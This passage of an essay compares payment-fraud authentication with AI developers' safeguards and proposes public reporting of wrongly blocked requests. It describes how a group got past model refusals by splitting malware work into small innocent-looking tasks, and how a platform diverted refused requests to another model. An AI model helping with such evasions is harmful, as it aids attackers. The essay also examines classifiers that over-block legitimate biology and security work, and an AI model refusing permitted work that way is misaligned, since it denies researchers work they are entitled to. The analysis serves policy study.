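An identity check also covers only the account holder. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In another, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key is much like a stolen card number, so the payment lesson that a second factor makes stolen credentials less useful applies almost directly. But software uses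 API keys with no person present to answer a challenge.

Even perfect authentication misses fraud in which criminals trick the real payer into approving a transfer. Scientists can be deceived too. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have passed any identity check and answered questions about their purpose honestly. Unlike a deceived payer, who loses her own money and has a strong reason to report it, a deceived scientist may endanger strangers and never find out.

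The model can also be deceived. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group seeking help with malware, but the safeguards did less well when the group split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. In payments, the remedy was to check where the money was going as well as who was sending it. The closest AI equivalents are checking whether a tester has permission to attack a particular system and looking at an account's requests together. Both require more information about users than a passport check does.

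### Who pays for mistakes

The European mandate binds every payment firm in the market, so a shop can't easily win customers by dropping the check. It also specifies who pays if a firm skips authentication and fraud occurs. AI developers choose their own safeguards, so users get very different treatment. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes how three AI models handled the same vaccine question differently.

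The user bears most of the harm from a wrongful block. The developer may lose a subscription, but the user may lose an afternoon to rewording her question, or drop an experiment. If the developer answers a request that leads to a disaster, it could lose far more than it earned from the answer. Its position is much like that of a card issuer, which earns too little from a purchase to want to waive the check.

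Government pressure can strengthen this bias. In June 2026, a single report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards led to export controls. Anthropic considered the reported technique minor but responded with a classifier that interrupted more harmless coding. Officials seem to have applied no comparable pressure over the extra false positives. Complaints and competition do push toward looser safeguards, and Anthropic relaxed both its biology and cyber safeguards within three months of launch without a regulator telling it to.

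Users outside well-known institutions have less influence. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic in Brazil objects that special access favours selected organisations while ordinary university researchers get blanket refusals. This is one person's complaint, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that only institutions with an existing service agreement can join its biology programme.

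Payment law compensates some victims of fraud, but not buyers whose banks wrongly decline their payments, and regulators don't count those buyers. AI developers are starting to repeat this omission. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would help companies agree on how serious it is when a harmful request gets through, but they have no such scale for legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked.

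### The dispute over wide safety margins

Anthropic's argument for a wide margin starts from how large the harm could be. It cites its own tests of Fable 5 and a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Under the threshold rule, a large enough harm justifies blocking requests that are almost certainly innocent.

The second argument is that launching with a crude but broad classifier spared everyone outside the blocked fields a delay. Blocked biologists lost little, since they would have had no access during a delay either, and programmers and historians gained. This is a good defence of the June launch, but a weaker defence of continuing the block once the developer has had time to build something more precise. Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology after the August update.

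There is some evidence that strict classifiers limit what suspicious users get. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for it, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and the case supports blocking the most dangerous research more than blocking an extra margin of requests around it.

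The critics' strongest evidence comes from computer security. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with the weaker Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. The difference suggests how much defenders could lose without the best models, though the two searches weren't a controlled comparison.

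Critics also argue that blocks achieve little when other models can do the same work. *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, says that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter asked the government to lift its export controls and did not ask Anthropic to narrow its margin. It does say, however, that Fable's protections were so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day.

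The harness, the software that steers a model and gives it tools, matters as well as the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a Prague company reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. Another group matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models.

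Anthropic's best reply is that other models may match Fable 5 on known results without matching it on the hardest problems. It says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws only when other widely available models can't find them. A classifier has to decide before anyone knows how hard a flaw will be to find, so it also catches some easier searches. Vetted access can also give defenders what they need. Mozilla's results came from a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, so they support giving trusted defenders access at least as much as they support loosening the limits on a public model.

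The critics can answer with Anthropic's own severity scale, which includes an example based on Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would score as severe if it found Log4Shell before any other tool could, but zero if it found the flaw today, because every scanner now detects it. By the same reasoning, the case for blocking a task weakens as other models become able to do it, so a developer should have to justify its margin again every few months.

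Critics can also point out that blocking can be dangerous. A missed flaw in a hospital's network or a delayed vaccine could lead to deaths, and research on toxins can lead to medicines. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom. Counting only the catastrophes that a model might cause would make almost any block look worthwhile.

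The critics have the better case on routine vulnerability searches, where Anthropic's tests support them and the company has since loosened its rules. Their argument about weaker models has much less support for advanced biology. Some critics also expected the early blocks to be temporary. Matt Suiche, who had complained that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, called them "understandable" at such an early stage and predicted they would evolve, according to AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails*.

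### Lessons that carry over

The clearest lesson is to report both error rates together, since either one alone is easy to game. Biology testers have started to do this. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it permits safe ones.

It also makes sense to tie exemptions to results, as transaction risk analysis does. Serious AI misuse is too rare to measure results by, so a developer would have to count more frequent outcomes, such as planted attacks that get through an access tier and members of that tier found to have resold their accounts.

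Early failure rates are a poor basis for permanent policy, because both payment challenges and Fable's biology safeguards improved within a year. But payment challenges seem to have stopped improving after 2021, so a developer shouldn't assume that its safeguards will keep getting less disruptive for legitimate users.

Harm can also move, as it may have done when criminals turned from stolen cards to tricking people into making transfers. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of life scientists. Its developer built a mechanism to identify requests that Claude would refuse and send them to a competitor's model instead, and he tested that none of them reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. This is direct evidence that users whom a safeguard was meant to stop can take their requests elsewhere, though one platform can't show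 how common this is. In Anthropic's own figures, the diverted requests would look like harmful requests that had stopped.

### A public report of false positives

Payment researchers could study the mandate because the law forced firms to report. The EBA's *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018) require firms to report the number and value of all payments and of fraudulent ones every six months. Firms break the figures down by authentication method, exemption, type of fraud and location, and record who bore the losses. But the guidelines exclude payments that firms blocked on suspicion of fraud. Europe therefore has detailed figures on false negatives but none on false positives, and an AI report that copied the form exactly would have the same gap.

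| Payment firms report | AI developers could report |
|---|---|
| Number and value of payments | Number of requests, sessions and users in each field, such as biology or cybersecurity |
| Authentication method and reason for any exemption | Type of friction and access tier |
| Fraudulent payments, by type | Misuse discovered later, by type, and the share of planted attacks that got through |
| Losses, by who bore them | Tasks abandoned, time lost and fees charged for refused requests |
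| Nothing on blocked payments | Expert review of a random sample of interrupted sessions |

The last row would need the most work. Suppose a developer interrupts 60,000 of its two million biology sessions in six months, and outside experts review a random 1,000 of the interrupted sessions.

| Experts' judgment | In the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and outside what the developer means to block | 700 | 42,000 |
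| Dual-use, with no sign of harmful intent | 240 | 14,400 |
| Harmful | 10 | 600 |
| Impossible to tell | 50 | 3,000 |

By the developer's narrow definition, 2.1% of biology sessions were false positives. Adding the apparently legitimate dual-use work raises the figure to 2.8%. Publishing both figures would stop a developer from improving its record by widening the range of requests it intends to block. The "impossible to tell" row needs to stay in the report, because otherwise reviewers would have to guess and could guess in the company's favour. The estimate of harmful sessions is rough, because ten in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a total of about 300 to 1,100.

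The report should also state how many people were interrupted and how many of them had more than, say, ten interruptions, because the average alone wouldn't show whether the harm was concentrated in a few people.

Two of the EBA's smaller rules are worth copying. Firms must correct earlier figures, going back at least a year, when they learn something new. A similar rule would suit AI misuse that is discovered late. Some small payment firms may report once a year instead of twice, and a similar concession would keep the work manageable for small AI developers.

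Attackers would read the report too, and a high miss rate in a narrow category would show them where to try. Developers could instead publish figures for broad fields and give the details only to a government body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, could be that body for American companies. Privacy is harder to reconcile with the review, because some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data, so nobody can sample their blocked sessions afterwards. The developer could still count those interruptions and state what share the reviewers could not see.
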